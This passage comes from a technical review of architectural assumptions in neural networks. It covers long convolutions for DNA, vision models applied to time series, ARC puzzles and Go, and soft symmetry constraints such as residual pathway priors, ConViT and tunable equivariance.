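A window as long as the whole sequence would normally need one weight for every distance. Ku and colleagues instead build the weights from decaying curves, so that the weight at distance j is a sum of terms R·λʲ, and training adjusts only the numbers R and λ. With R = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the layer computes

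y[t] = x[t] + 0.5 y[t − 1].

It can therefore run as a recurrent network that stores a single number, so generation takes little compute. In a related method, Romero uses a small network to compute the weight for any distance, so the designer does not have to pick a window for each data set. Both methods keep weight sharing but drop the small window.

Ku and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on 400 billion DNA letters to compare layouts. Guessing among the four letters with equal probability gives a perplexity of 4.

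| Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 3.09 |
| Long convolutions, plus five attention layers | 2.87 |
| Two short convolutions for each long one, plus five attention layers | 2.88 |
| Short, medium and long convolutions, plus five attention layers | 2.83 |

The attention-only model is left with 1.63 bits of uncertainty per letter, and the best mixture of attention and convolution with 1.50. Replacing two-thirds of the long convolutions with windows of seven letters barely worsened the result, so much of the benefit seems to be local. The comparison does not include convolution without attention. It also covers only one training budget, so it does not show whether the attention-only model would catch up with more data. At 7 and 40 billion weights, the mixed design trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimised transformer.

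AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is, from about a million letters of DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in earlier models between input length and resolution. Some made predictions for single letters but read 10,000 letters or fewer, while others read 200,000 to 500,000 letters but made only one prediction for each block of 32 or 128.

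AlphaGenome shortens the DNA sequence with convolutions, applies a transformer, then expands the result back to single letters. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, which applied the model to disease variants, gives the transformer's resolution as 128 letters. The input has 1,048,576 letters, so the transformer handles 8,192 positions, or about 67 million pairs of positions, compared with about 1.1 trillion at full resolution. Connections that skip the transformer carry fine detail to the output.

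AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a mutation does. Its convolutions detect local motifs and downsample the sequence, which makes attention over a million letters of DNA computationally feasible. Its success suggests that ConvNova's poor result with downsampling was specific to that network.

### Proteins and time series

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, so two positions far apart in the chain can touch, and a single small window cannot cover both. Kevin Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research nevertheless found in 2022 that dilated convolutional networks, pretrained by filling in hidden amino acids, were competitive with transformers of similar size and worked on longer proteins than the leading transformers of the time accepted. A dilated stack can span a whole protein of a few hundred amino acids within about ten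 layers, which helps explain why locality hurts less here than in a long document.

Convolution suits a time series when a pattern means the same thing whenever it occurs. A heartbeat looks the same at any moment of a recording, so weight sharing fits. Electricity demand at 6 p.m. means something different from the same demand at 3 a.m., and a shared detector can't account for this unless the designer adds the time of day as an extra channel. Slow trends cause a similar problem, because a level that was high in the first year may be ordinary in the fifth.

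The linear model that performed best in the first section's share-price comparison is close to a convolution. A moving average is a causal convolution with equal weights, so the model's weekly, monthly and quarterly averages are three convolutions with window lengths chosen by hand.

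## Image networks on data drawn as pictures or grids

The networks in the previous section convolve along one axis. Researchers also convert sequences and other data to two dimensions so that they can use an image network, sometimes one pretrained on photographs. The conversion helps only if the resulting picture satisfies the two assumptions of a convolution, and a picture made from a table usually doesn't because the table's columns have no order.

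Any gain from converting data to images can come from the network's architecture or from its pretraining on photographs. To separate the two, researchers also train the same network from random starting weights.

### Sound as a picture

A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Software makes one by cutting the recording into short overlapping slices and measuring the energy at each frequency in each slice. Moving a pattern sideways changes only when the sound happens, but moving it up or down changes its pitch.

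The scale of a spectrogram's vertical axis affects whether one detector can fit the same note at different pitches. A note at 200 Hz usually has overtones at 400 and 600 Hz, and the same note an octave higher has frequencies of 400, 800 and 1,200 Hz. On a linear axis, the gaps grow from 200 to 400 Hz, so a detector that fits the low note does not fit the high one. On a logarithmic axis, each frequency f sits at height log₂ f, so doubling every frequency adds 1 to every height. The pattern moves up without changing shape, and one shared detector fits both notes. This suits a network that has to recognise a violin at any pitch, but not one that has to name the note, because a final pooling step over the whole picture discards the height.

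In a spectrogram, two sounds at the same time and frequency add up, whereas a solid object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. Mirroring a spectrogram left to right also turns a rising siren into a falling one, while a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

Weights learned from photographs are still a good starting point when recordings are scarce. Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020), in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, found that standard convolutional networks did better from ImageNet weights than from random ones. An ensemble of the pretrained networks reached 92.89% on ESC-50 and 87.42% on UrbanSound8K, the best results at the time on two datasets that each have fewer than 10,000 clips. *Urban Sound Tagging using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports faster and better training from ImageNet weights on a task where many labels had fewer than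 100 positive examples. With those weights frozen, the network did worse than the baseline, so the features learned from photographs needed further training on sound.

The advantage of pretraining mostly disappears with enough recordings. On AudioSet, which has about two million clips, *Audio classification with Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings* (2023) reports that pretrained networks led clearly for the first few passes through the data, but that randomly initialised networks then largely caught up, often ending level or slightly behind.

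### Time series folded by their period

*Harnessing Vision Models for Time Series Analysis* (2025) lists five main ways to turn a time series into an image: line plots, heatmaps, spectrograms and two kinds of square image with time on both axes. The most successful for forecasting is a heatmap of the series folded by its period.

Ten days of hourly electricity demand form a series of 240 numbers with a period of 24. Placing the days side by side as columns gives a picture 24 pixels high and 10 wide. A 3 by 3 window centred on hour t then covers hours t − 1, t and t + 1, and the same three hours on the day before and the day after. In the original series, a window would have to span 51 hours to include those nine values. However, 11 p.m. and midnight are consecutive hours that end up far apart in the picture, at the bottom of one column and the top of the next.

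*VisionTS* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to turn forecasting into image repair. It relies on a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained on ImageNet to reconstruct photographs with three-quarters of their patches hidden. The method draws the folded series in grey on the left of an image and hides the right. The network fills in the hidden part, and the method converts the brightness of that part into forecast values.

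With no training on time series, VisionTS had an average squared error of 0.309 across six data sets. The three MOIRAI forecasting models, trained on 27 billion time-series observations, had errors of 0.310 to 0.329. The lead over the best MOIRAI model is negligible, and all three did better than VisionTS on weather data. LaMa, a convolutional network that fills gaps in photographs, also forecast about as well as MOIRAI, so the approach does not depend on one network.

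Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Images to Signals*, ran the comparison with random starting weights. They used different vision transformers for classification and forecasting, each with the type of picture that suited it best. The table gives accuracy (higher is better) for two classification tasks and squared error (lower is better) for three forecasting tasks. ETTh1 contains hourly readings from electricity transformers.

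| Version | Gestures | Handwriting | ETTh1 | Weather | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph weights, all retrained | 88.4% | 36.4% | 0.558 | 0.273 | 1.781 |
| Photograph weights, only normalisation layers retrained | 81.6% | 28.5% | 0.409 | 0.225 | 1.837 |
| Photograph weights, frozen | 84.0% | 27.8% | 0.452 | 0.308 | 2.037 |
| Random starting weights | 73.4% | 24.3% | 0.475 | 0.241 | 1.723 |
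| Linear layer in place of the transformer | 78.6% | 22.4% | 0.423 | 0.255 | 2.291 |

For classification, every network that started from weights trained on photographs did better than the one that started from random weights. On gestures, the randomly started network did worse than a linear layer, so the benefit there came from pretraining, not the architecture. The forecasting results are less clear. Retraining all the pretrained weights gave a larger error than starting from random weights on all three data sets, but retraining only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signal, gave a smaller error on two of them.

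Image models also improve little on a specialised model. PatchTST, a transformer that works on the series directly, nearly matched the best image model on ETTh1 and weather, with errors of 0.413 and 0.226, and clearly beat it on illness, with an error of 1.443. The image models took about 20 times as long per forecast.

Folding also builds in a preference for repetition. Suppose a series repeats exactly every L steps and the software cuts it into segments of length (i/k)L. The same segment then recurs after

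n = k / gcd(i, k)

segments, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With a period of 24 hours, segments of 24 recur immediately (n = 1), segments of 12 recur after two, and segments of 20 only after six. On two sets of transformer readings, the forecasting error rose and fell with n as Zhao and colleagues varied the segment length. They conclude that the network forecasts mostly by combining past periods, which leaves it poorly suited to series without a strong rhythm.

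They also found that two vision transformers with attention restricted to local windows classified time series less accurately than two with global attention. They attribute this to local windows implicitly treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears, whereas position in these pictures represents time or frequency. The networks also differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

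*VisionTS++* (2025) continues the image model's pretraining with time series. Its two versions lowered the error on ETTm1, the transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, from 0.374 to 0.360 and 0.354.

### Puzzle grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle gives two to four examples of an input grid and its output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Many rules are visual, such as reflecting a shape or letting blocks fall, but most early systems represented the grids as text, which separates a cell from the one below it by a whole row.

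Li (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, found that a plain vision transformer failed to learn the rules of the corpus's grid puzzles even with plentiful, noise-free examples, and that it needed better information about two-dimensional position and objects.

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) train a vision transformer with 18 million weights on ARC puzzles only. They place each grid on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, at a random position and enlarged by a random whole-number factor. The transformer reads the canvas in patches of 2 by 2 pixels. A patch that covers four cells can have 10⁴ = 10,000 values, compared with 10 for a patch of one cell, which makes memorising patches harder. For each new puzzle, the network trains for about 70 seconds on the puzzle's own examples and on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of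 them.

The table shows how accuracy on the first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, rose as they added each assumption about images.

| Added to the previous version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 26.8% |
| Position in two dimensions | 43.0% |
| Patches of 2 by 2 pixels | 45.4% |
| Random placement on the canvas | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement | 54.5% |

How much each step appears to help depends on the order of the steps. Adding two-dimensional position at the start improved performance by 16.2 points, but removing it from the finished system lowered performance by only 3.5.

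Because no photographs were involved, the gain came entirely from the architecture and the altered copies. Stronger built-in assumptions did not help further. U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and expand it again, reached 47.5% with 17 million weights and 48.3% with 55 million. The transformer has less locality built in than the U-Nets and learned part of its tolerance to shifts from the random placements. The U-Nets and the transformer all beat the best recurrent model trained only on ARC, which reached 44.6%.

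The vision transformer solved 8.3% of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and a combination of a transformer and a U-Net solved 11.1%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on the competition's private puzzles. General-purpose models have since scored much higher. The results table of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026. GPT-5 scored 1.9% and 44.0% a year earlier. The vision results are still useful evidence of what a small network can learn from 400 training puzzles.

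### Go boards

A Go position is already a grid, so it needs little conversion. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the input to KataGo, a leading open-source program. Each of the 19 by 19 points has 22 yes-or-no features, such as whether it holds a black stone, and another 19 numbers describe the whole game, including its rules. Convolution suits local patterns in Go well, because a small group of stones usually has the same strengths and weaknesses wherever it is on the board. Groups near the edges are an exception, since a stone in the corner, for example, has two neighbouring points instead of four.

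Some patterns, however, link distant parts of the board. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board, and a single stone near the far corner can decide the outcome. KataGo's designers put information about potential ladders into the input. They also added global pooling, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) justifies by the limited reach of convolution. At several stages, the network takes the mean and maximum of some channels over the whole board, passes them through a dense layer, and adds the results to the other channels at every point on the board. Each point thus receives a summary of the board, but the summary does not record where each feature was.

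Attention can connect particular points on a Go board. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built networks from six blocks, each convolutional or a transformer, and trained them from scratch by self-play on a 9 by 9 board. They measured the networks' win rates against four versions of KataGo.

| Blocks, in order | Win rate | Time per position |
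|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional | 54.6% | 3.1 ms |
| Six transformer | 39.9% | 8.1 ms |
| Transformer, four convolutional, transformer | 43.9% | 4.6 ms |
| Two convolutional, transformer, two convolutional, transformer | 60.8% | 4.6 ms |

The margin of error is about two points. Every program had two seconds to search, so the pure transformer could examine fewer than half as many positions as the convolutional network. Its poor result therefore reflects its slowness as well as its lack of a local bias. The two mixed networks in the table take equally long, so speed does not explain why the one that began with convolution won far more often. This result suggests that a network should detect local shapes before it relates them across the board.

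On the full board, Ju and colleagues trained ten-block networks on a million human games. Adding transformer blocks raised the win rate from 53.6% to 60.9% and the accuracy on ladders from 59.15% to 80.01%. The transformer blocks also helped against an attack that tricks KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. In positions from 24 such games, the attack's probability of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%.

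The convolutional network's receptive field was large enough for these patterns. Its ten blocks contain 20 convolutional layers, and 18 layers with 3 by 3 windows can carry information from one corner to the opposite one. But doing so takes nearly every layer, which leaves little depth for using the information. A transformer block can relate the two corners in one step.

### Ten tasks, one standard image network

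For *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) assembled ten tasks with grid or sequence data to test whether methods developed for photographs work on other data. They compared a baseline Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, to specialised models and to architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses the network's layers. The table gives errors for five of the tasks. For architecture search, it shows the method that ranked best among the general-purpose ones.

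| Task | Wide ResNet | Architecture search | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 23.35 | 24.02 | 19.39 |
| Photographs projected onto a sphere | 85.77 | 48.23 | 67.41 |
| Fluid flow | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Distances within proteins | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Cosmic rays in telescope images | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.127 |

Even on photographs, the Wide ResNet's error was about 20% higher than the specialised model's. The gap was no larger for protein distances, but for fluid flow the Wide ResNet's error was nine times that of the specialised model, a Fourier neural operator. This model in effect uses convolutions as wide as the whole grid. It shares weights like an ordinary convolution but isn't limited to a small window, which suits a problem where conditions in one place affect the flow everywhere.

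On a sixth task, recognising 18 hand gestures from muscle signals, the Wide ResNet had the lowest error of all the methods, including the specialised model. It did badly on spectrograms of everyday sounds, with an error of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, while another convolutional design reached 0.60. Perceiver IO, a general-purpose transformer with no built-in grid structure, did worse than the Wide ResNet on seven of the ten tasks, often by a wide margin. So convolution was usually a better starting assumption than none, although the Wide ResNet was often far from the best method.

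Performance on photographs was also a poor guide to which convolutional network to choose for other kinds of data. Tu and colleagues compared 15,625 small architectures and found that their ranking on one photograph collection closely matched their ranking on others, but was uncorrelated with their ranking on muscle signals or fluid flow.

Some of the same researchers then tested how well a standard network could do if only its windows changed. In *Efficient Architecture Search for Diverse Tasks*, Shen, Khodak and Talwalkar (2022) kept the layout of the Wide ResNet and let their method, DASH, choose each layer's window size and dilation. The search replaces every convolution with a weighted mixture of candidates, trains the mixing weights together with the network's own, keeps the candidate with the largest weight in each layer, and retrains the result. Because convolution is linear, the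 software can add the candidate detectors together and apply one convolution instead of running each candidate separately.

Earlier searches mostly considered windows of at most 5 and dilations of at most 2, which together span at most 9 positions. DASH's candidates include windows of 15 and dilations of 127. It beat the hand-designed models on seven of the same ten tasks. On six of the ten, searching and retraining together took less than twice as long as training the standard network once.

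## Turning a hard constraint into a soft one

DASH can change a convolution's window, but the convolution still applies the same weights at every position. This constraint is too strict when a symmetry holds except for one small effect. A designer can keep such a symmetry as a preference by letting the network depart from it but penalizing the departure.

### Where exact symmetry fails

To test their pendulum example, Finzi and colleagues simulated two masses hanging from springs in a light, steady wind, a horizontal force of about 0.09 in the simulation's units. In still air, turning the whole system about the vertical axis does not change its energy. In the wind, a mass one unit downwind has 0.09 less energy than it would in still air, and a mass one unit upwind has 0.09 more. A half-turn takes one position to the other, so a network with built-in rotation symmetry has to assign them the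 same energy and cannot represent the wind's effect, however many trajectories it trains on.

A preferred camera angle causes a similar failure, which is why the rotation-equivariant networks in the first section did best when their later layers kept only some of the rotations. Each of those layers still imposes a hard constraint, so the designer has to decide in advance which rotations to drop and in which layers.

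A ring of six cells shows why convolutional networks are so poor at reporting positions, the weakness that Liu and others found. Suppose one cell holds a 1, the others hold 0, and the network has to output the position of the 1, from 0 to 5. A convolutional network that ends by pooling over the whole ring gives the same output for all six inputs, because they are shifted copies of each other. The remedy, CoordConv, adds a channel that holds each cell's position c. A detector one cell wide can then compute

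ReLU(c + 10x − 10),

where x is the value in the cell. The result is c where x = 1 and zero everywhere else, because c is never more than 5, so summing over the ring gives the position. If training sets the weight on the coordinate channel to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution again. CoordConv is therefore a mild kind of soft constraint.

Bogatskiy and others used a similar remedy in particle physics. They built a network with the exact symmetry of special relativity to classify particle collisions, then broke the symmetry with extra inputs that mark the axis of the collision. In all these cases the designers knew what broke the symmetry, whereas penalties are useful when designers don't know what breaks it.

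### Penalising the part that breaks the symmetry

Any weight matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a remainder. In the earlier layer for a robot's two legs, swap symmetry requires rows of the form (a, b) and (b, a). Suppose the data favour slightly different weights for the two legs:

```
1.0  0.2       0.9  0.2       0.1   0.0
0.2  0.8   =   0.2  0.9   +   0.0  -0.1
```

The symmetric part is the average of the matrix and a copy with its rows swapped and its columns swapped. The squared entries of the symmetric part sum to 1.70, and those of the remainder sum to 0.02.

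Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries*, penalise only the remainder. The penalty for each layer is λ/2 times the sum of the remainder's squared entries, which is 0.01λ in this example, and the total is the sum over all layers. For a convolution on the ring, the symmetric part replaces each entry of the matrix with the average of its diagonal, so the penalty pulls the separate copies of a weight towards a common value. This generalises the two-weight penalty from the first section.

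Kim and colleagues also prove that the penalty limits how far the whole network can depart from equivariance. If the weights and inputs have limited size, this departure is at most a constant times the summed sizes of the remainders. The bound holds for every input within the size limit, including inputs unlike the training data, but the constant depends on the network's depth and can be large.

### Residual pathway priors

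Finzi and colleagues write each layer's weights as a sum, W = A + B, where A must respect the symmetry and B is unconstrained. They took the idea from residual networks, in which a block computes x + h(x), so h has to learn only the change to x. Similarly, B has to learn only what A cannot express.

The preference comes from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Both sets of weights have Gaussian priors with mean zero, and the prior on A has the larger variance. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty for each set of weights. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights divided by twice their prior variance.

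B can also hold symmetric matrices, so the symmetric part of W can draw on both sets of weights and its variance is the sum of the two. Only B can supply the remainder. With variances of 100 for A and 1 for B, the matrix above costs

- 1.70 / (2 × 101) ≈ 0.008 for the symmetric part, and
- 0.02 / (2 × 1) = 0.010 for the remainder.

The prior penalizes the remainder slightly more than the symmetric part, although the remainder's sum of squares is 85 times smaller. For the same sum of squares, a departure from symmetry always gets the larger penalty, even if B has the wider prior, because both variances add up in the symmetric part and the remainder has only B's. No function is ruled out, though, since B can be any matrix. The same method works for other constraints, and a dense network with this prior built around a convolution performed nearly as well as a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

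### Exact, approximate and wrong symmetry

Finzi and colleagues tested the method on the double pendulum and on predicting the moment of inertia of five point masses (how strongly they resist being spun). They used variances of 100,000 and 1 and trained ten times for each setting.

When the symmetry was exact, the soft network generalised nearly as well as one with the symmetry built in. When they broke the symmetry, by adding wind to the pendulum or a term tied to one fixed axis to the moment of inertia, the soft network did better than both the hard network and a dense one. They also imposed symmetries that were plainly wrong. For the pendulum they used rotations about every axis, although gravity acts only along the vertical. For the moment of inertia they used every linear transformation that preserves volume, which includes stretches. With these wrong symmetries, the hard networks could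 not make accurate predictions, while the soft ones did about as well as dense networks.

Kim and colleagues repeated the moment-of-inertia test with networks that all had about the same number of weights. The table gives mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Symmetry in the data | Dense | Hard, all rotations | Residual pathway prior | Penalty of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for all rotations | 4.25 | 1.13 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
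| Exact about the vertical axis only | 2.69 | 46.32 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| Approximate for all rotations | 6.81 | 10.65 | 4.16 | 0.34 |

The residual pathway prior again avoided the worst failures of the hard constraint. But with exact symmetry its error was more than twice that of the hard network, which contradicts the claim that softening the constraint adds almost no error. Its results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 1.43). Matching the networks' sizes may also explain part of the gap, because a layer that stores two sets of weights can have fewer units for the same total number of weights. The penalty of Kim and colleagues needs only one set.

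Building in a symmetry doesn't guarantee a good result, even when the task has that symmetry. In a second task, Kim and colleagues had networks predict the average similarity in direction between three points, which does not change under rotation or scaling. The network with the hard symmetry constraint had an error of 0.110, compared with 0.041 for the dense network. The residual pathway prior's error was also 0.110, so it seems to have kept the weaknesses of the symmetric layers it started from.

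### Robot control

Robots have many approximate symmetries. A simulated swimmer moves in much the same way forwards and backwards, but a reward for moving forwards breaks the symmetry. Finzi and colleagues trained six simulated robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network (the policy) chooses movements and another (the critic) estimates the reward they will bring. They gave both networks a residual pathway prior. Every robot except Humanoid, a two-legged figure with 17 motors, learned from less experience than it did with dense networks.

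With the prior in the critic, training on Humanoid became unstable, and none of the settings Finzi and colleagues tried made it reliable. They suspect two causes. The symmetric layers multiply features together, so outputs can grow without limit if the inputs are badly scaled. The researchers also had to work out by experiment what every number in a robot's state meant, which is error-prone.

Humanoid trained when only the policy had the prior, but this version helped little on the other robots. The policy learns from the critic's estimates, so if the critic treats left and right differently, the policy learns to do so too.

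They also trained networks on 50,000 recorded transitions to predict a robot's motion many steps ahead. The table gives the prediction error and the equivariance error as percentages.

| Robot and measure | Dense | Residual pathway prior |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, error after 10 steps | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Swimmer, error after 100 steps | 3.9 | 2.75 |
| Swimmer, equivariance error | 46 | 19 |
| Ant, error after 10 steps | 4.2 | 5.2 |
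| Ant, error after 100 steps | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Ant, equivariance error | 36 | 31 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the prior raised the prediction error by about a quarter at every distance. The network with the prior was hardly more symmetric than the dense one, so there may have been little left to gain from the symmetry. Training took 45 minutes instead of 15. A soft constraint can therefore make results worse than no constraint, even though the soft network can represent everything the dense one can.

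### Attention that starts out as a convolution

A preference can also come from the starting weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, dense networks that started as convolutional ones stayed close to convolution. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to transformers in *ConViT*.

In a vision transformer, each attention head in a layer gives every patch of the photograph a weighted average of all the patches. In ConViT the weight that one patch gives another is

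(1 − s) × content weight + s × position weight.

The content weight depends on how well the two patches match. The position weight is proportional to exp(−α|δ − Δ|²), where δ is the offset from one patch to the other, Δ is the offset on which the head is centred, and α sets how sharply the head focuses there. With α = 2, and ignoring image edges, a head puts 62% of its position weight on the patch at Δ and 8% on each of that patch's four nearest neighbours. With α = 5, the patch at Δ gets 97%.

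Nine heads centred on the nine offsets of a 3 by 3 block together act like a 3 by 3 convolution, because each head supplies the weights for one offset and uses them at every position. The gate s is a learned number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.73, so the layer begins close to a convolution but its content part can also learn. No penalty keeps a head near its starting state.

d'Ascoli and colleagues needed the gate because convolutional starting weights in ordinary positional attention helped early in training but lowered the final accuracy. The position scores were so large that the layer ignored content.

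"ConViT: Improving Vision Transformers with Soft Convolutional Inductive Biases" compares ConViT with DeiT, a plain vision transformer with carefully tuned training, on fractions of ImageNet. The networks made more passes through the smaller sets, so every network saw the same total number of images.

| Share of the training images | DeiT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
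| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT's lead over DeiT shrinks from 13 points with about 64 photographs per class to 1.5 points with the full set, as expected if the preference matters most when data are scarce. In this comparison, ConViT had 27 million weights to DeiT's 22 million and processed images about half as fast.

When DeiT and ConViT networks with 48 million weights each were trained on 10% of the images, DeiT reached 47.8% accuracy and ConViT 59.7%. A version with attention to relative position, but without the convolutional initialization or trainable gates, reached 54.6%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from giving the layers the relative positions of patches, rather than from imitating a convolution.

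After training, ConViT's gates in layers 6 to 10 had fallen to nearly zero, so those layers almost ignored relative position. Some heads in the first five layers still used it. This pattern suits photographs, where early layers detect local detail. ConViT loosens locality more than it loosens weight sharing, since even a head that attends only to content applies the same matching rule to every patch.

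### Relaxed convolutions and temporary constraints

Relaxed group convolutions, which Rui Wang and others introduced in 2022, mix several shared detectors in proportions that can vary. A simple form for the ring is

y[m] = Σₗ cₗ[m] Σₙ wₗ[m − n] x[n],

where each detector wₗ is the same everywhere and the coefficients cₗ[m] depend on position. With one detector and equal coefficients, this is an ordinary convolution. With one detector and free coefficients, the layer can respond more strongly to a pattern in some places than in others, but it cannot look for a different pattern there. With a window of three, three detectors are enough to give every position its own weights.

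The number of detectors thus limits how far the layer can depart from symmetry. Wang and others add a penalty to discourage departures within that limit. Kim and colleagues describe a related version for steerable convolutions (a family of rotation-equivariant layers) in which the weights themselves depend on location.

A designer can also impose the constraint for only part of the training. Converting a convolutional network into a dense one partway through training removes the constraint abruptly, while ConViT's gates loosen it gradually. Training can also tighten the constraint, starting with an unconstrained path alongside the symmetric one, gradually raising the penalty on the unconstrained path, and finally deleting it. The extra path may help training find a good solution, and the finished network is exactly symmetric and no slower than one with a hard constraint.

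### A dial with an error bound

Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, limit how quickly a layer's output can change under a transformation. Suppose a unit reads the brightness at points around a circle, and its weights form a wave with k peaks. If the image rotates by a small angle φ (in radians), the output changes by at most about kφ times the product of the sizes of the weights and the input. The fewer peaks the wave has, the closer the output is to invariant under rotation.

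For any layer and symmetry group, Rahman and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the weight patterns that play the role of these waves and the speed σ of each. They keep the patterns with speeds below a cut-off b and remove the rest. The layer becomes exactly symmetric when b is near zero and stays unchanged when b is large. For shifts, removing the fast patterns amounts to blurring, which explains the earlier observation that blur filters make convolutional networks less sensitive to shifts.

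They prove that the error of an invariant layer, relative to the size of its weights and its input, is at most

b √n r + ε.

Here n is the number of independent kinds of transformation, r is the size of the largest transformation, and ε is the error from treating a large transformation as a scaled-up small one. For rotations of a two-dimensional image, n = 1 and r = π.

This guarantee excludes nothing when it has to cover all angles. Rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the relative error can never be more than 2. A wave has to return to its starting value after a full turn, so k is a whole number, and any cut-off that keeps a non-invariant wave is greater than 1. The bound is then above π, which is already more than 2. No bound over all angles can be lower than 2, because a wave with one peak changes sign under a half-turn, which gives a relative error of exactly 2.

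The cut-off is more informative for limited rotations. Under a 30-degree turn, the relative change is at most 2 sin(15°) ≈ 0.52 for a wave with one peak and 1.73 for a wave with four. The proofs also cover one linear layer at a time rather than a whole network, so in practice the cut-off is tuned by experiment.

The method works well as an adjustable constraint. It needs no extra weights and fits existing networks, because it only removes some of the patterns in their weights. Rahman and colleagues applied it to trained image networks, trained them further, and tested them on ImageNet photographs, both as given and rotated by up to 30 degrees. A standard vision transformer's accuracy rose from 81.67% to 82.28% on the original photographs and from 77.29% to 80.56% on the rotated ones. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.4 points. In experiments on handwritten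 digits, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and invariance than residual pathway priors, with about half as many weights.

Pedestrian path prediction, a task without images, supports a middle setting between exact equivariance and none. Rahman and colleagues tested models on five scenes and averaged the error over original and rotated inputs. An exactly equivariant transformer did worse than a plain one in four scenes. The softly equivariant one had the lowest average distance from the true path in all five.

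### Unseen rotations

Wang (June 2026) argues in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* that soft methods give up the main benefit of symmetry. Wang trained networks to predict how an object moves after an action, using only a quarter of the possible orientations about one axis, and then tested them on other orientations.

If the network f is equivariant and the true motion y turns with the object, the error on a rotated example is

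‖f(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g f(x) − gy‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖.

The last step holds because a rotation does not change lengths. The error is therefore the same at every orientation, whatever the weights are, but it need not be small. In Wang's test on three-dimensional point clouds with 512 training examples, the equivariant network had a relative error of 0.433 at every orientation, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. A dense network with seven times as many weights had an error of 0.217 at the orientations it had seen and 3.15 at random ones. On recordings of a real robot arm, both networks predicted familiar poses about equally well, but the dense network's error rose 11-fold when tested over all rotations.

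Wang then tested a soft model based on residual pathway priors, which adds the output of an unconstrained network to that of an equivariant one and penalises the unconstrained output. The simulated motion included a term tied to a fixed axis, which was set to four strengths starting from zero. At the greatest strength, the softest model fitted the training orientations 225 times better than the hard network in two dimensions and 431 times better in three. But the softer the model, the worse it generalised to unseen orientations. The hard network's error at unseen orientations was at most 1.5 times its error at seen ones. This ratio was between 34 and 71 for the dense network, and the soft models fell between the two networks. Even when the true motion was exactly symmetric, the softest model's deviation from symmetry was about 100,000 times that of the hard network, which deviated only through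 rounding errors.

Larger dense networks and more data did not remove the gap. Wang trained dense networks with up to 313 times as many weights as the equivariant one and increased the number of training examples up to 16-fold. The random rotations in training covered only part of the range. In two dimensions, the ratio of error on unseen rotations to error on seen ones rose from 30 for the smallest network and data set to 49 for the largest, because error on seen rotations fell faster. In three dimensions, the ratio stayed between 41 and 106.

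Training on random rotations over the whole range mostly closed the gap. The ratio fell to 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three, and with enough examples the dense network had lower error at random orientations than the equivariant one. When a planner used the predictions to turn objects, the dense network trained on all rotations was still 7% less accurate at unfamiliar orientations than at familiar ones, while the equivariant network was equally accurate at both.

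The objection is therefore strongest when the symmetry is exact and nobody can supply rotated training examples. Rotated examples are usually easy to make, since a designer who knows enough to build the symmetry in also knows how to rotate the data. Wang acknowledges that the experiments are small, with networks that train on a laptop, and that most of the simulated motions come from the same kinds of operation that the equivariant network uses, which helps it.

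The soft model may also generalise to unfamiliar orientations worse than it has to. Wang's penalty applies to the free network's outputs, and penalising outputs at familiar orientations does little to restrain them elsewhere. Finzi et al. and Kim et al. penalise weights instead, and Kim et al. prove a bound showing that nearly symmetric weights give nearly symmetric behaviour on unseen inputs too. Approximate symmetry can therefore carry over to new orientations, to a degree that depends on the strength of the preference.

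### Setting the strength

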